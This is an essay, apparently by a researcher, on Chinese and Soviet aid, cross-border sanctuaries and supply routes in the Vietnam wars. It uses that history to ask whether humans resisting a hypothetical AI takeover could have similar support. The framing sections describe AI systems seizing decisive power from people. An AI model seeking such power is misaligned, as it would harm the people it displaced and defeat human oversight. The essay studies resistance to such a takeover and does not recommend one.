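# Soviet and Chinese Aid, Cross-Border Sanctuaries and the Ho Chi Minh Trail in the Vietnam Wars, and Whether Humans Resisting an AI Takeover Could Have Their Like

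## The two wars in Indochina and what outside help means

Between 1946 and 1975 the Vietnamese communists fought two wars, the first against France and the second against the United States and the South Vietnamese government it supported. Both foreign powers were far richer and better armed, and both withdrew. For most of those years China and the Soviet Union supplied the communists with weapons, food, fuel and advisers. Communist troops also used Laos and Cambodia to move supplies and recover between campaigns. How much this help explains the outcome is relevant to whether people could resist AI systems that had taken power from them.

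### The war against France

France had ruled Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia together as French Indochina since the late nineteenth century. Japan overthrew the colonial regime in 1945. After Japan's defeat later that year, the communist leader Ho Chi Minh proclaimed an independent Democratic Republic of Vietnam. France decided to take its colony back, and fighting broke out in the south almost at once. By the end of 1946 it had spread across the country. Ho led the Viet Minh, the movement that fought the French.

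No foreign government recognised Ho's state until January 1950, when China and the Soviet Union did so within days of each other. Nguyen and Miller (2024), in the *Introduction* to the first volume of *The Cambridge History of the Vietnam War*, trace the change to Mao Zedong's victory in the Chinese civil war in 1949, which put a friendly government on Vietnam's northern border and allowed weapons, supplies and military advisers to cross. The United States backed France, paying for about 40 percent of French campaigns in Indochina by 1952 and close to 80 percent by 1954, according to *The Economics of the Vietnam War* (2024).

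Until 1950 the Viet Minh held scattered patches of territory. That year, with their first full divisions and new Chinese support, they crushed the French at Cao Bang, near the northern border, which opened a direct supply route from China. Goscha (2024), in *The Battle of Điện Biên Phủ*, describes their territory in 1954 as a sickle that ran from the Chinese border, around Hanoi, and down into central Vietnam. That spring, about 51,000 Viet Minh regulars besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, a valley in the far northwest, and the garrison surrendered after 56 days.

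Diplomats meeting in Geneva agreed on a ceasefire that July. According to *Geneva Accords and the Division of Vietnam*, from the US government's Vietnam War Commemoration, communist forces would withdraw north of a demilitarised zone near the 17th parallel and French forces south of it, and a general election within two years would give the country a single government. China and the Soviet Union pressed Ho to accept, although his army had just won the largest battle of the war. Their pressure was only part of the reason for the partition. Goscha points out that Ho's party had concluded that it could not yet defeat the French in all of Indochina, feared that the Americans would intervene, and had driven its own population close to breaking point.

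### The war against the United States

The election never took place. Ngo Dinh Diem, the anticommunist who led the southern state, refused even to discuss it. By the late 1950s his police had destroyed the communist organisation in parts of the South. In 1959 the party leadership in Hanoi authorised small rural uprisings in the South. They grew into an insurgency, and in December 1960 Hanoi announced the formation of the National Liberation Front to lead it. Americans called the insurgents the Viet Cong.

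Each side then turned to its patron. The number of American military advisers in the South rose from several hundred in 1961 to more than 16,000 in 1963. Hanoi sent men south through Laos and a larger flow of weapons by sea. China agreed to deliver large quantities of small arms and promised to send troops to help defend North Vietnam if the United States attacked it.

In November 1963 South Vietnamese generals overthrew and murdered Diem. The next month Hanoi's leaders secretly approved a rapid expansion of the war, hoping to win in perhaps two years, before American combat troops could arrive. Nguyen and Miller call this a fateful miscalculation. In March 1965 President Lyndon Johnson began Rolling Thunder, a sustained bombing campaign against the North, and landed marines at Da Nang in the South. The American force in South Vietnam peaked at 543,000 in April 1969, according to *The War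 in Numbers* (2024).

Nguyen and Preston (2024), in the *Introduction* to the second volume of the Cambridge history, count four main belligerents in this war:

- North Vietnam, often called simply Hanoi after its capital, whose regular army was the People's Army;
- the National Liberation Front in the South, which took its direction from Hanoi;
- South Vietnam, formally the Republic of Vietnam, with its capital at Saigon;
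- the United States.

China and the Soviet Union are missing from that list, although both sent military personnel to North Vietnam.

The Tet Offensive of early 1968, a wave of communist attacks on South Vietnamese towns and cities, failed on the battlefield but broke the American will to continue the war. Johnson ended Rolling Thunder that November. His successor, Richard Nixon, withdrew American troops in stages, built up the South Vietnamese army, and backed ground attacks on the communists' supply lines in Cambodia in 1970 and in Laos in 1971. Nixon also courted Moscow and Beijing, by then bitter rivals, hoping they would cut their aid to Hanoi.

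In the spring of 1972 Hanoi launched a large conventional offensive with new Soviet and Chinese arms. Nixon resumed heavy bombing of the North in the Linebacker campaigns and mined its ports. Nguyen and Asselin (2024), in the *Introduction* to the third volume, note that the Soviet Union and China protested only mildly.

The United States, the two Vietnamese states and a Provisional Revolutionary Government that Hanoi had created to represent the southern insurgents signed the Paris agreement on 27 January 1973. It provided for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of all foreign troops within 60 days, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of January 28*. The two Vietnams were fighting again within weeks of the signing, and the last American troops left on 29 March.

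South Vietnam also depended heavily on its patron. Figures in *The Economics of the Vietnam War* show that American aid was worth more than the country's entire economic output from 1971 to 1973. Aid then fell from $3.9 billion in 1973 to $1.6 billion in 1974, and North Vietnamese tanks entered Saigon on 30 April 1975. Nguyen and Asselin attribute the collapse to the aid cuts, Hanoi's skilful final campaigns, a failing economy and the unpopularity of President Nguyen Van Thieu's government. South Vietnam lost despite having the richer patron, so outside help alone does not explain the war's outcome.

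### Borders, ports and passes

North Vietnam was a little smaller than Washington State. Supplies from its allies could enter by land from China or by sea, mainly through Haiphong, the port that served Hanoi. The CIA's *The Economy of North Vietnam* (1973) lists two rail connections with China, at Dong Dang in the northeast and Lao Cai in the northwest, and about a dozen roads. In 1971 ships carried roughly 90 percent of the country's imports, and Haiphong handled 2.09 million of the 2.23 million tons that arrived by sea.

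North Vietnam used Haiphong heavily but could manage without it. When American mines closed the ports in May 1972, imports moved to the roads and railways from China, and the North Vietnamese extended a fuel pipeline to the Chinese border. But these routes worked only as long as China let both Soviet and Chinese goods through.

Getting supplies from North to South Vietnam was a separate problem. The direct route crossed the demilitarised zone, which was short and heavily defended. The longer route, the Ho Chi Minh Trail, ran west over the Annamite mountains through passes such as Mu Gia, then south through Laos and back east into South Vietnam. Further south, the trail continued into Cambodia, whose border with South Vietnam ran from the Central Highlands to the Gulf of Thailand and came within forty miles of Saigon.

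Laos was officially neutral, and a second Geneva agreement had reaffirmed this in 1962. *Laos at War* (2025) dates the "Secret War" there from the same year. *Unvarying Indochinese idea, evolving Indochinese strategies* (2024) argues that from 1945 to 1975 Hanoi planned for Laos, Cambodia and both halves of Vietnam as one interconnected whole.

### How unequal the sides were

*The Economics of the Vietnam War* estimates that in 1955 the United States produced a quarter of the world's economic output and Vietnam about 0.3 percent. In 1965, when the marines landed, the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million in its armed forces, while North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 in its forces, according to *How the Weak Win Wars*, a study of asymmetric conflict. Most of those Americans in uniform never went to Vietnam, so the ratio on the battlefield was different, but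 the gap in firepower was real. American fighter-bombers and B-52s dropped about 6.7 million tons of munitions on Indochina between 1964 and 1973, while the United States and Britain together had dropped less than 2.8 million tons in the whole European theatre of the Second World War. According to *The War in Numbers*, which gives both totals, the Indochina figure leaves out most of what helicopters, gunships and cargo planes delivered.

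North Vietnam could not have closed this gap with its own factories. Industry made up about a fifth of its output, and the CIA found only three significant machine-building plants, which produced obsolete lathes and drill presses, small diesel engines and simple farm machinery. The country could not build jet fighters or guided missiles. Comparing its industry with America's therefore leaves out the Soviet factories that made the missiles Hanoi's gunners fired.

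Historians differ on how much outside aid mattered. Nguyen and Preston acknowledge the aid but still find the disparity in resources stark, and they argue that American wealth and firepower mattered little in a war without a front line. *The Economics of the Vietnam War* credits Soviet and Chinese resources, together with Hanoi's own mobilisation, with sustaining the communist war effort against improbable odds. Both accounts can be true, though Nguyen and Preston give outside help a smaller role.

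### Patrons, sanctuaries and interdiction

A patron is a state or other power outside a conflict that supplies one side with arms, money, advice, troops or protection. A sanctuary is territory where a fighting force can rest, train and store supplies because its enemy cannot or will not attack there in full strength. American aircraft dropped more than twice as much on Laos as on North Vietnam, but Laos still served as a sanctuary because no American army came to occupy the ground. Interdiction means attacking supply routes to stop or reduce what reaches the enemy's front, and most of the bombing of Laos was interdiction.

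Outside help can do at least six different jobs for the weaker side.

- Supply is the most visible. North Vietnam imported all of its petroleum, finished steel and vehicles, according to the CIA, and from 1967 to 1971 ships brought in between 460,000 and 800,000 tons of food a year. Grants and credits from communist countries paid for almost all of a trade deficit that peaked at about $680 million in 1969.
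- Training makes the supplies usable. Chinese advisers began to train the Viet Minh's army in 1950, and an earlier CIA study, *Foreign Influence on the North Vietnamese Economy*, found that North Vietnam still relied heavily on other communist countries to equip and train its forces in the years up to 1963.
- Foreigners can substitute for local manpower. If they repair the railways, the men who would have done it can go to the front. This was valuable to a country of some 20 million people whose army, by the CIA's estimate, had taken more than a million men out of civilian work since 1965.
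- Guerrillas can hide from aircraft, but a port or a power station cannot, and so a state at war needs protection from air attack. Soviet and Chinese aid gave North Vietnam what Nguyen and Preston rate as one of the most effective air-defence systems in the world.
- A patron can deter escalation: the stronger side holds back for fear of bringing the patron into the war. China had sent its army into the Korean War in 1950, which made its promise to Hanoi easy to believe. American commanders in Vietnam never received permission for a large ground invasion of the North.
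- A safe rear lets a beaten army survive. After its terrible losses in the Tet Offensive and the attacks that followed, the communist side pulled its forces back across the Laotian and Cambodian borders to regroup.

Some of these jobs are easier to disrupt than others. Bombing a road can reduce supply, but it does not affect a promise to intervene. A safe rear doesn't depend on a patron the way missiles do, because it mainly requires land that the enemy will not occupy.

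The weaker side can also last for some time without a great power behind it. The Viet Minh fought on from 1947 through 1949, before China and the Soviet Union recognised their state, and the French did not destroy them. But they won no victory on the scale of Dien Bien Phu in those years. Survival and victory may well have had different causes, and the case that outside help was decisive is stronger for victory.

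### Why the case bears on an AI takeover

An AI takeover is a seizure of decisive power by AI systems whose aims differ from those of the people they displace. None has happened. People resisting one would probably start out weaker in industry and firepower, as the Vietnamese communists did, and perhaps by a much wider margin. Vietnam is a well-documented case of the weaker side winning, and much of what sustained that side came from outside the disputed territory. If that help was essential, a human resistance would need some equivalent of Soviet factories, a Chinese border and the forests of Laos, and a worldwide takeover might leave it none.

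## Chinese advisers and weapons in the war against France, 1950–1954

The Viet Minh gained China's backing in early 1950. Ho Chi Minh crossed into China on foot in late January, having walked barefoot for seventeen days by his own account, and reached Beijing on the 30th to ask for arms and economic aid. Mao was in Moscow, so Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader of the Chinese party, received Ho and advised Mao by telegram to grant all his requests, which Mao did. *China and the French Indochina War* (2024), a chapter that relies heavily on Chinese party documents, reports that Ho then went to Moscow, hoping to win Soviet help as well.

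Stalin gave Ho little help. He cared most about Europe, distrusted Ho's intentions and doubted that Ho's state could do much, so he passed the request on to the Chinese. This fitted his agreement with Liu the previous summer that China would take the larger part in promoting revolution in East Asia. Chen Jian's *China and the First Indo-China War, 1950–54* (1993) cites Chinese researchers with access to the archives, who confirmed that Stalin refused direct military and financial support. Ho travelled back to Beijing on the same train as Mao and Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, and they promised to do their best for him.

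China's leaders had their own reasons for helping the Viet Minh. They wanted to spread revolution on the Chinese model, and they expected trouble with the United States in Korea, the Taiwan Strait or Indochina. Remnants of the defeated Chinese Nationalist army had also fled to the Vietnamese border.

### The advisers

Three Chinese officers did most to turn the promised aid into an army. Luo Guibo, a veteran of guerrilla war against Japan, arrived first, as Beijing's representative to the Vietnamese party. Luo (1992) recalls in *A Glorious Model of Proletarian Internationalism*, a memoir published in China, that Liu told him to expect a three-month mission, but he stayed for eight years. Much of his early work was financial, because Ho and Giap, the Viet Minh's commander, told him that food and currency were their most urgent problems. Luo helped them set up a grain tax and stabilise their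 currency, and he writes that by 1951 the soldiers were no longer going hungry.

In April 1950, the Vietnamese party asked China for advisers, both at army headquarters and at lower commands. China formally established the Chinese Military Advisory Group in late July with 79 experienced officers, and it reached Vietnam in August. Wei Guoqing, who had commanded an army corps in China, led the group. Mao had told its members to help build a regular army and to help plan and carry out large operations. For the first campaign, they joined the headquarters of Vietnamese divisions, regiments and battalions.

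The third man, Chen Geng, came only for that campaign, after Ho asked for him by name. He ran Yunnan, the Chinese province on Vietnam's northern border, and had known Ho since they met at the Whampoa military academy in southern China in the mid-1920s, according to *Chen Geng (1903–1961)*, an entry in the Université du Québec à Montréal's dictionary of the war.

Mao told the advisers not to give orders. He warned Luo never to behave like an imperial envoy and reminded him of Li De, a German whom Moscow had sent to the Chinese Red Army in the 1930s and whom Mao blamed for disastrous defeats. In his telegrams to the Vietnamese leaders, Mao routinely added that his views were for reference only. He may have meant this, but the Vietnamese depended on Beijing for shells and can hardly have judged its advice on merit alone.

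The Chinese trained Vietnamese troops on both sides of the border. Giap sent troops to the Wenshan area of Yunnan, where the Chinese re-equipped them and reorganised them into larger formations. Zasloff (1967), in *The Role of the Sanctuary in Insurgency*, a RAND Corporation study based on French and English sources, cites an estimate that up to eighteen battalions had crossed into China by autumn 1950. By the ceasefire in 1954, some 40,000 Vietnamese soldiers had reportedly trained in China, including engineers at Nanning and tank crews at Wu Ming.

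Regiment 9 is one example of the change. In 1948 it had 1,800 men in six battalions, with two mortars and two 75 mm guns. In 1951 it had 3,500 men in three much bigger battalions, with 24 mortars, nine recoilless guns and 18 machine guns. Some of these weapons may not have come from China, since the Viet Minh also captured many from the French.

### The Border Campaign

In the summer of 1950, French garrisons still held the main crossings from China. Their posts lined Colonial Route 4, a dirt track at most twelve feet wide that ran near the frontier from Lang Son through That Khe and Dong Khe to Cao Bang. The Viet Minh had ambushed so many convoys on it that the French were supplying Cao Bang by air, according to the military-history site HistoryNet. UQAM's *Cao Bằng, Battle of* records that the Viet Minh had tried and failed in February to open a route to Yunnan through the northwest.

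Giap's staff first planned to attack both Cao Bang and Lao Cai, farther west. A shortage of grain forced a choice, and after nearly three months of discussion the two parties settled on Cao Bang. Between April and September China sent more than 14,000 guns, 1,700 machine guns, about 150 artillery pieces and 2,800 tons of grain. Chen cabled his plan to Beijing on 22 July. The Viet Minh would start by taking the small posts around Cao Bang rather than storming Cao Bang itself. They would then wait for the French to send help up the road from Lang Son and destroy the relief force while it was strung out. The Chinese communists had fought their civil war in much this way.

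The campaign began on 16 September with an attack on Dong Khe, between Cao Bang and Lang Son. About 300 Foreign Legionnaires held the post for two days, under cloud too thick for air support, and lost it on the 18th. Its loss cut Cao Bang off by road. The French commander, General Marcel Carpentier, went ahead with a plan to evacuate Cao Bang, and a column of 3,500 men under Lieutenant Colonel Le Page moved north to meet the garrison. The French also struck at Thai Nguyen, the Viet Minh capital. Chen insisted on keeping up the pressure at Cao Bang.

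Le Page failed to retake Dong Khe on 2 October. The next day he left the road for the hills to the west, where the Viet Minh surrounded him among limestone cliffs near the hamlet of Coc Xa. That day Lieutenant Colonel Charton led the garrison out of Cao Bang. Carpentier had ordered him to destroy his trucks and guns and to move fast, but he took them along, together with some 500 townspeople. Charton had covered only nine miles by the following dawn. Around noon he received new orders to go to Le Page's aid, so he destroyed the vehicles, left the civilians behind and had his men hack their way through the brush.

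The remnants of the two columns met near Coc Xa on 7 October, and the combined force soon fell apart. About 300 men reached That Khe, which the French then abandoned. On 17 and 18 October the French also abandoned Lang Son, which was not under direct threat, and left behind enough stores to supply a Viet Minh division for at least a year. They then abandoned Lao Cai.

According to Chinese statistics, the French had lost nearly 3,000 men by 13 October, while UQAM puts their losses at some 7,000, most of them prisoners. HistoryNet reports that the victorious Viet Minh committed 30,000 men and that as many as 9,000 of them died, many from wounds that Giap's medical service could not treat in time.

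The French also left behind more than 8,000 rifles, 1,200 submachine guns, 940 machine guns and 125 mortars. The Viet Minh, who had won the battle with the help of Chinese weapons, thus gained well over half as many small arms and machine guns as China had delivered in the preceding six months.

The border mattered more than captured weapons. China extended its railway from Nanning to the border near Lang Son, and Vietnamese labourers under Vietnamese and Chinese engineers built roads on the Vietnamese side. The CIA's undated intelligence report *Acquisition of War Materiel by the Democratic Republic of Vietnam* describes an order for soldiers and civilians to carry about 30 kilograms of grain each to Cao Bang, where the troops collected Chinese munitions for the return journey.

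French aircraft attacked garages, warehouses and convoys inside Vietnam, and the Viet Minh responded with camouflage, night driving and faster road repairs. China gave Giap's army a sanctuary, because the French lacked the aircraft to threaten the depots there. Zasloff points out that the French could not expect American bombers to do it either, since the United States was refraining from bombing China even during the Korean War.

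### Defeat in the delta and the turn to the northwest

The next campaign went badly. Giap took his best divisions into the Red River Delta, the flat rice country around Hanoi, hoping to break the French there. His Chinese advisers had discussed the plan with him, and Beijing had endorsed it. Between late December 1950 and June 1951 he mounted three offensives against a new French commander, General Jean de Lattre de Tassigny, whose artillery caused heavy casualties each time. Methods that had destroyed columns on a mountain track did not work against prepared defences in open country, and Giap gave up in mid-1951.

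De Lattre then seized Hoa Binh, a town on the route between the northern and southern parts of Viet Minh territory. Giap attacked it from November 1951 to February 1952, again with heavy losses, and withdrew. But Luo had suggested sending other units behind French lines in the delta at the same time, and they did so much damage that the French had to leave Hoa Binh to deal with them.

Early in 1952 Luo, who was standing in for Wei during Wei's long illness, recommended moving the main effort to the northwestern highlands next to Laos, where French posts were weak and far from Hanoi. The Vietnamese leadership accepted and asked whether China would send "volunteers", the name under which Chinese troops were fighting in Korea. On 22 July the Central Military Commission in Beijing replied that Chinese troops would not operate across the border and that the Vietnamese should concentrate their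 forces and take the easiest targets first.

Zasloff, who had no access to Chinese documents, believed that the Viet Minh needed supplies rather than men and would have tolerated large numbers of Chinese soldiers only if the Americans had intervened. The 1952 request suggests that they were less wary than he thought. His reasons for Beijing's reluctance to send troops are better supported: France did not threaten Chinese territory, the Viet Minh were in no serious danger of destruction, and Chinese troops in Vietnam might have brought in the Americans. Mao had told Luo in 1950 that China would fight openly in Korea but help Vietnam covertly. The secrecy helped in 1954, when President Eisenhower was considering whether to rescue the French. He later wrote that he had lacked "incontrovertible evidence" of open Chinese participation, which made it harder to justify intervention to other countries.

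The northwest campaign began on 14 October 1952, and within two months the Viet Minh held large parts of the region without the help of Chinese troops. They failed only at Na San, where the French had built a fortified camp around an airstrip and supplied it by air. Goscha, in *The Battle of Điện Biên Phủ*, shows how carefully Giap's staff and the Chinese studied this defeat. To take such a camp, they would need far more artillery, partly to wreck the airstrip, as well as anti-aircraft guns to keep supply planes away and trucks and porters to sustain a long siege.

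Even so, in August 1953 the Vietnamese leaders decided, on Giap's initiative, to return to the delta. Luo reported this to Beijing, which sent two telegrams within a week urging them to stay in the northwest. Ho sided with the Chinese, and after much debate the leadership reversed the decision. Beijing also obtained the French commander's whole plan for the coming year and passed it to the Vietnamese. Giap still tested the delta that autumn and lost more than 1,000 men of one division there, which probably did as much as the telegrams to settle the matter.

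### Supplying the siege of Dien Bien Phu

French paratroopers landed at Dien Bien Phu on 20 November 1953. Wei proposed surrounding them, and the Vietnamese leadership made the valley its main target. During the siege China sent more than 200 trucks, 10,000 barrels of oil, over 100 artillery pieces, 3,000 guns, 60,000 shells and about 1,700 tons of grain. It also sent back four Vietnamese anti-aircraft battalions that had been training in China. When French defences stopped an assault at the end of March, engineering experts came from the Chinese army in Korea to advise on trenches and tunnels.

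Beijing told its advisers not to economise on shells and promised to deliver as many as they needed. Two more battalions from the Chinese training camps, armed with recoilless guns and Soviet-designed Katyusha rocket launchers, arrived just before the final attack in May.

Artillery decided the battle of Dien Bien Phu. French gunners had assumed that the Viet Minh would have to fire from behind the surrounding hills, whose crests were too high for shells to clear and still land in the valley. Giap's crews instead dug their howitzers into the forward slopes and aimed straight at the camp, as the Chinese had done in Korea. Within four days they had made the airstrip largely unusable. Goscha attributes three-quarters of the French side's losses to artillery. Estimates of the number of 105 mm howitzers range from twelve to twenty-four. A French intelligence officer who counted twelve told Zasloff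 that eight came from China and the rest from French stocks. Zasloff judged that the artillery attack could not have succeeded without Chinese ammunition.

Viet Minh supply officers gathered 25,000 tons of rice for the campaign by purchase, persuasion and force, in a region where their earlier operations had already caused famine. Yunnan supplied 1,870 tons between February and April. The trucks carried the heavy weapons and ammunition most of the way, but 261,453 conscripted porters did much of the remaining hauling, many of them pushing loaded bicycles. Others rebuilt the roads after each French raid. Goscha estimates that about 25,000 Vietnamese, including civilians, died in the whole campaign.

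### How much China sent

According to Vietnamese sources cited in UQAM's *Aid, Chinese Communist*, China supplied 21,517 tons of military and economic aid between May 1950 and June 1954, or about 430 tons a month. The table compares the yearly figures with estimates that the historian George Tanham took from French army records and Zasloff reproduces. The yearly figures add up to four tons more than the stated total.

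| Period | Vietnamese count (tons) | Monthly average (tons) | French army estimate (tons a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–December 1950 | 3,983 | 498 | none given |
| 1951 | 6,086 | 507 | 10–20 |
| 1952 | 2,160 | 180 | 250 late in the year |
| 1953 | 4,400 | 367 | 400–600 |
| January–June 1954 | 4,892 | 815 | 1,500 in March, 4,000 in June |

The French estimates are higher from 1952 onwards but implausibly low for 1951. The CIA's *Chinese Communist Military Aid to Viet Minh Troops* (1950) put deliveries between 1 July and 10 August 1950 at 570 tons, or a little over 400 tons a month, which roughly agrees with the Vietnamese count for that year. French intelligence probably missed most of what crossed the border in 1951.

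The gap is reversed for 1954, and timing may explain part of it. Between July and September, mostly after the ceasefire, the Viet Minh received another 11,546 tons of weapons and equipment and 1,116 vehicles that the Chinese and Soviets had already budgeted for them. The weapons and equipment averaged more than 3,800 tons a month, close to the French figure for June.

Other Western estimates are higher still. A French general, Jean Marchand, put Chinese and Soviet aid at 2,000 tons a month in 1953, and the historian Bernard Fall gave an undated figure of 3,000 to 5,000 tons. The Vietnamese count may well be too low. Charles Kraus argues in *A border region 'exuded with militant friendship'* (2011) that historians have missed much of what China's border provinces sent on their own. He notes that Guangxi alone shipped 1,533 tons of grain in July 1950.

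American aid to France was much larger by any of these estimates. Marchand estimated it at 10,000 tons a month in 1953, five times his figure for the communist side and about 27 times the Vietnamese figure. Zasloff put the overall ratio at perhaps nine to one. His French informant also thought Chinese material had never exceeded a fifth of the Viet Minh's total supplies.

Tonnage is a crude measure, though. If the Vietnamese total for 1950 includes the 2,800 tons of grain that China sent for the Border Campaign, most of that year's aid was food. The rice that the Viet Minh collected for Dien Bien Phu weighed more than all the Chinese aid in their four-year count. But they could find rice in Vietnam, whereas they had no factories that could make tens of thousands of howitzer shells.

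### Who won the battles

Chinese and Vietnamese accounts of this aid differ sharply. Luo quotes a letter of 14 October 1950 in which Ho told Mao that the all-out assistance of the Chinese and Soviet parties was the principal cause of the victory at Cao Bang. Ho singled out Chen Geng, Luo, Wei and several others for praise. Giap's book on the war, published in Hanoi in 1961, mentions the boost to morale from Mao's victory but no Chinese weapons or advisers. When the French writer Jules Roy asked North Vietnamese officers in 1963 about Chinese command at Dien Bien Phu, they were indignant, and Giap dismissed the idea as a legend. Roy concluded that no Chinese had served at divisional or regimental command posts during the battle.

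Neither version is fully reliable. Ho was thanking a patron from whom he wanted more, and Luo was writing for a volume in Mao's memory. Chen Jian warns that Beijing released its documents selectively, at a time of open hostility with Hanoi, and he finds that Chinese works cover the defeats of early 1951 in much less detail than the victories before and after them. Vietnamese leaders had hidden the aid during the war to protect their standing as nationalists, and China also kept quiet about it for years afterwards, so Roy's informants had strong reason to keep denying it.

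The telegrams are better evidence than the memoirs because they were written to conduct the war rather than to defend a view of it later. They show that Chen Geng designed the Border Campaign, that Beijing kept the main effort in the northwest in 1953, and that the Chinese endorsed the failed delta offensives. Giap's staff and the Chinese advisers together first planned a quick assault on Dien Bien Phu for January 1954. Giap called it off because some of his guns were late and the French perimeter was stronger than expected. Vietnamese accounts accuse the Chinese of urging "human wave" attacks early in the siege. Chen Jian found no Chinese source that mentions the charge, even to deny it.

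Chinese advice seems to have mattered most in 1950, when the Viet Minh had little experience of large operations, and in choosing where to fight. But it was Giap who decided to postpone the attack at Dien Bien Phu, perhaps the most important decision of the battle.

### The price at Geneva

At the Geneva conference, China used the influence its aid had given it. Zhou Enlai, representing his government at a major international conference for the first time, wanted an agreement that would keep American bases out of Indochina and win China recognition as a great power. In March 1954, before the siege ended, he suggested to Ho that the Viet Minh might accept a dividing line across Vietnam. The Viet Minh agreed in principle, but after the victory on 7 May their delegate, Pham Van Dong, asked for control of most of the country and a recognised place for the communist movements in Laos and Cambodia.

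Zhou set about reducing these demands. On 15 June he and the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told Dong that the talks would fail unless he stopped denying that Viet Minh troops were in Laos and Cambodia. They also told him that these troops would have to leave. Dong gave way. In early July Zhou met Ho and Giap at Liuzhou in southern China. According to the Chinese minutes, Giap reported that the French side still had about 470,000 troops to his 300,000, and that conquering all of Indochina would take at least two or three more years and probably three to five. Zhou replied that the Americans would intervene if the communists asked for too much. Ho accepted a line at the 16th or 17th parallel.

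Dong was still reluctant, so Zhou spent part of the night of 12 July persuading him, promising that once the French had gone "all of Vietnam will be yours." The Viet Minh, who had at one point asked for a border at the 13th parallel and elections within six months, got a border at the 17th parallel and a two-year wait for elections. They also lost their claim to a separate communist administration in two provinces of Laos when Zhou agreed to stop supporting it in a meeting with the French premier on 18 July. French press reports described Dong as barely able to contain his fury.

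Members of the Viet Minh delegation told *The New York Times* that they could have controlled almost all of Vietnam within a year. After Vietnam and China fell out in the 1970s, Vietnam's Ministry of Foreign Affairs made the complaint official in *The Truth About Viet Nam-China Relations Over the Last 30 Years* (1979), which declared that the Vietnamese had been capable of liberating the entire country after Dien Bien Phu. China's reply, *Confession and Scandal* (1979), accused Hanoi of "monstrous lies".

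Giap's estimate at Liuzhou counts against Hanoi's claim, although it survives in a Chinese record. Ho's party also had its own reasons to settle, so it might have accepted partition without Zhou, but it would probably have held out longer over Laos and the date of the elections. According to Zasloff, a patron may later demand such political concessions in return for its aid, and the client cannot know how large they will be when it accepts the aid.

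## Chinese engineers, gunners and supplies in the war against the United States

The advisers who had helped Giap went home by March 1956, but China kept sending weapons. Between 1956 and 1963 it gave North Vietnam 270,000 small arms, nearly 200 million bullets and other equipment, worth 320 million yuan in all. This included 90,000 rifles and guns that Ho obtained in the summer of 1962 for the guerrillas in the South, enough for 230 battalions. Qiang Zhai gives these figures in *Beijing and the Vietnam Conflict, 1964–1965*, an article in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project. When the American bombing began in 1965, Hanoi asked China for men as well.

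### What Le Duan asked for

Le Duan, who led the Vietnamese party, went to Beijing with Giap in early April 1965, a month after the start of Rolling Thunder. He asked for volunteer pilots, volunteer soldiers, and engineers to build and repair railways, roads and bridges. He wanted the pilots to keep American bombers south of the 20th or 19th parallel, defend Hanoi, protect the main transport lines and raise morale. Liu Shaoqi answered on 8 April that China would do its best to supply whatever the Vietnamese needed and would send only the units they requested.

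In May, Ho secretly visited Mao and asked for help with twelve roads north of Hanoi. On the 30th, China signed a treaty to build twelve highways, totalling 1,785 kilometres, by the end of 1966, according to Shao and Zhang (2019), in *Reassessment of Beijing's economic and military aid to Hanoi's War, 1964–75*. Zhou Enlai told his generals that American attacks had reduced the flow of supplies to the South, so Hanoi was sending its own troops to build roads there and needed the Chinese to build roads in the North. Both governments therefore intended from the start for Chinese labour to replace Vietnamese labour.

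China never sent the pilots. Vietnam's foreign ministry claimed in its 1979 history of the quarrel with China that the Chinese General Staff had told Hanoi on 16 July 1965 that the time was not appropriate. Zhai suggests that China's air force was too weak and that Beijing wanted to avoid fighting the Americans directly. Hanoi came to rely more on the Soviet Union for its air defence.

### Railways, roads and guns

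Chinese troops began entering North Vietnam in June 1965. Erik Villard, a US Army historian writing for HistoryNet, counts 150,000 men in sixteen anti-aircraft divisions between August 1965 and March 1969, and 170,000 engineers who repaired roads, bridges and airfields. The Chinese also built a large base at Yen Bai in the northwest. Beijing insisted that none of its men serve near the demilitarised zone, where they might have met American troops.

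The gunners protected the border region, the rail junction at Yen Bai and the steelworks at Thai Nguyen. They served six-month tours, which gave more of China's anti-aircraft troops some combat experience. These details come from CherriesWriter's *Chinese People's Volunteers- Vietnam* (2026), a blog post that draws on the historian Xiaobing Li. American intelligence also placed the gunners north of Hanoi, along the two railways to China.

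By the end of 1967, after more than thirty months of bombing, North Vietnam's transport system could carry more than it had in 1964. The CIA's *Review of the Situation in Vietnam* (1967) gives Chinese construction troops part of the credit. Workers had laid a third rail on some lines so that Chinese standard-gauge trains could use the main route from the border. The road network had grown from 9,000–10,000 kilometres to 11,000–13,000, with at least eight motorable crossings into China, up from five, and three all-weather routes into Laos, up from one. If the Chinese finished all the highways in the treaty, and if these were new roads rather than improved old ones, they would account for nearly half of the increase even if it was as large as 4,000 kilometres. The routes from China were especially valuable because most weapons, Soviet as well as Chinese, came overland.

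About 1,100 Chinese soldiers died and 4,200 or 4,300 were wounded, most of them presumably in air raids. The soldiers' relations with their hosts were sometimes poor. Vietnamese officials restricted the soldiers' contact with local people, and once stopped a Chinese medical team from treating a woman whose life was in danger. Mao advised his troops to be less eager to help.

The bombing of the North ended in November 1968. That month Mao, who was unhappy about Hanoi's peace talks with Washington, suggested to Pham Van Dong that some Chinese troops could leave. The gunners had left by March 1969. Shao and Zhang date the end of the withdrawal to July 1970, but Zhai writes that the last Chinese troops left in August 1973. He may be counting the naval crews who arrived after the mining of 1972 to sweep American mines from the approaches to Haiphong.

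### How many Chinese there were at once

Chinese histories put the total number of Chinese troops at 320,000 and the peak at 170,000. Villard's figures for gunners and engineers also add up to 320,000. CherriesWriter's *How America Fought Chinese Troops in Vietnam* (2024) dates the peak to 1967. Shao and Zhang take both the total and the peak from an official Chinese military history published in 1989.

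In December 1967 the CIA estimated that there were up to 34,000 Chinese engineers and 16,000 gunners in the North, together less than a third of the supposed peak. Allen Whiting, an American political scientist with access to intelligence, also put the total at 50,000, while Vietnamese sources have claimed only 20,000. Hanoi had reason to play down Chinese help after the two countries fell out, but the American figures were uncertain too. When US intelligence agencies drew up a special estimate in 1965, *SNIE 10 12 65*, the acting head of the National Security Agency and the State Department's intelligence chief objected that nobody yet had a reasonable basis for counting the Chinese troops.

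The total of 320,000 can be reconciled with the CIA's count because units rotated. If 150,000 gunners served six months each over about 43 months, an average of 21,000 were in the country, fairly close to the CIA's 16,000. Similarly, 34,000 engineers at a time could add up to 170,000 over the whole deployment if each man stayed for nine months to a year.

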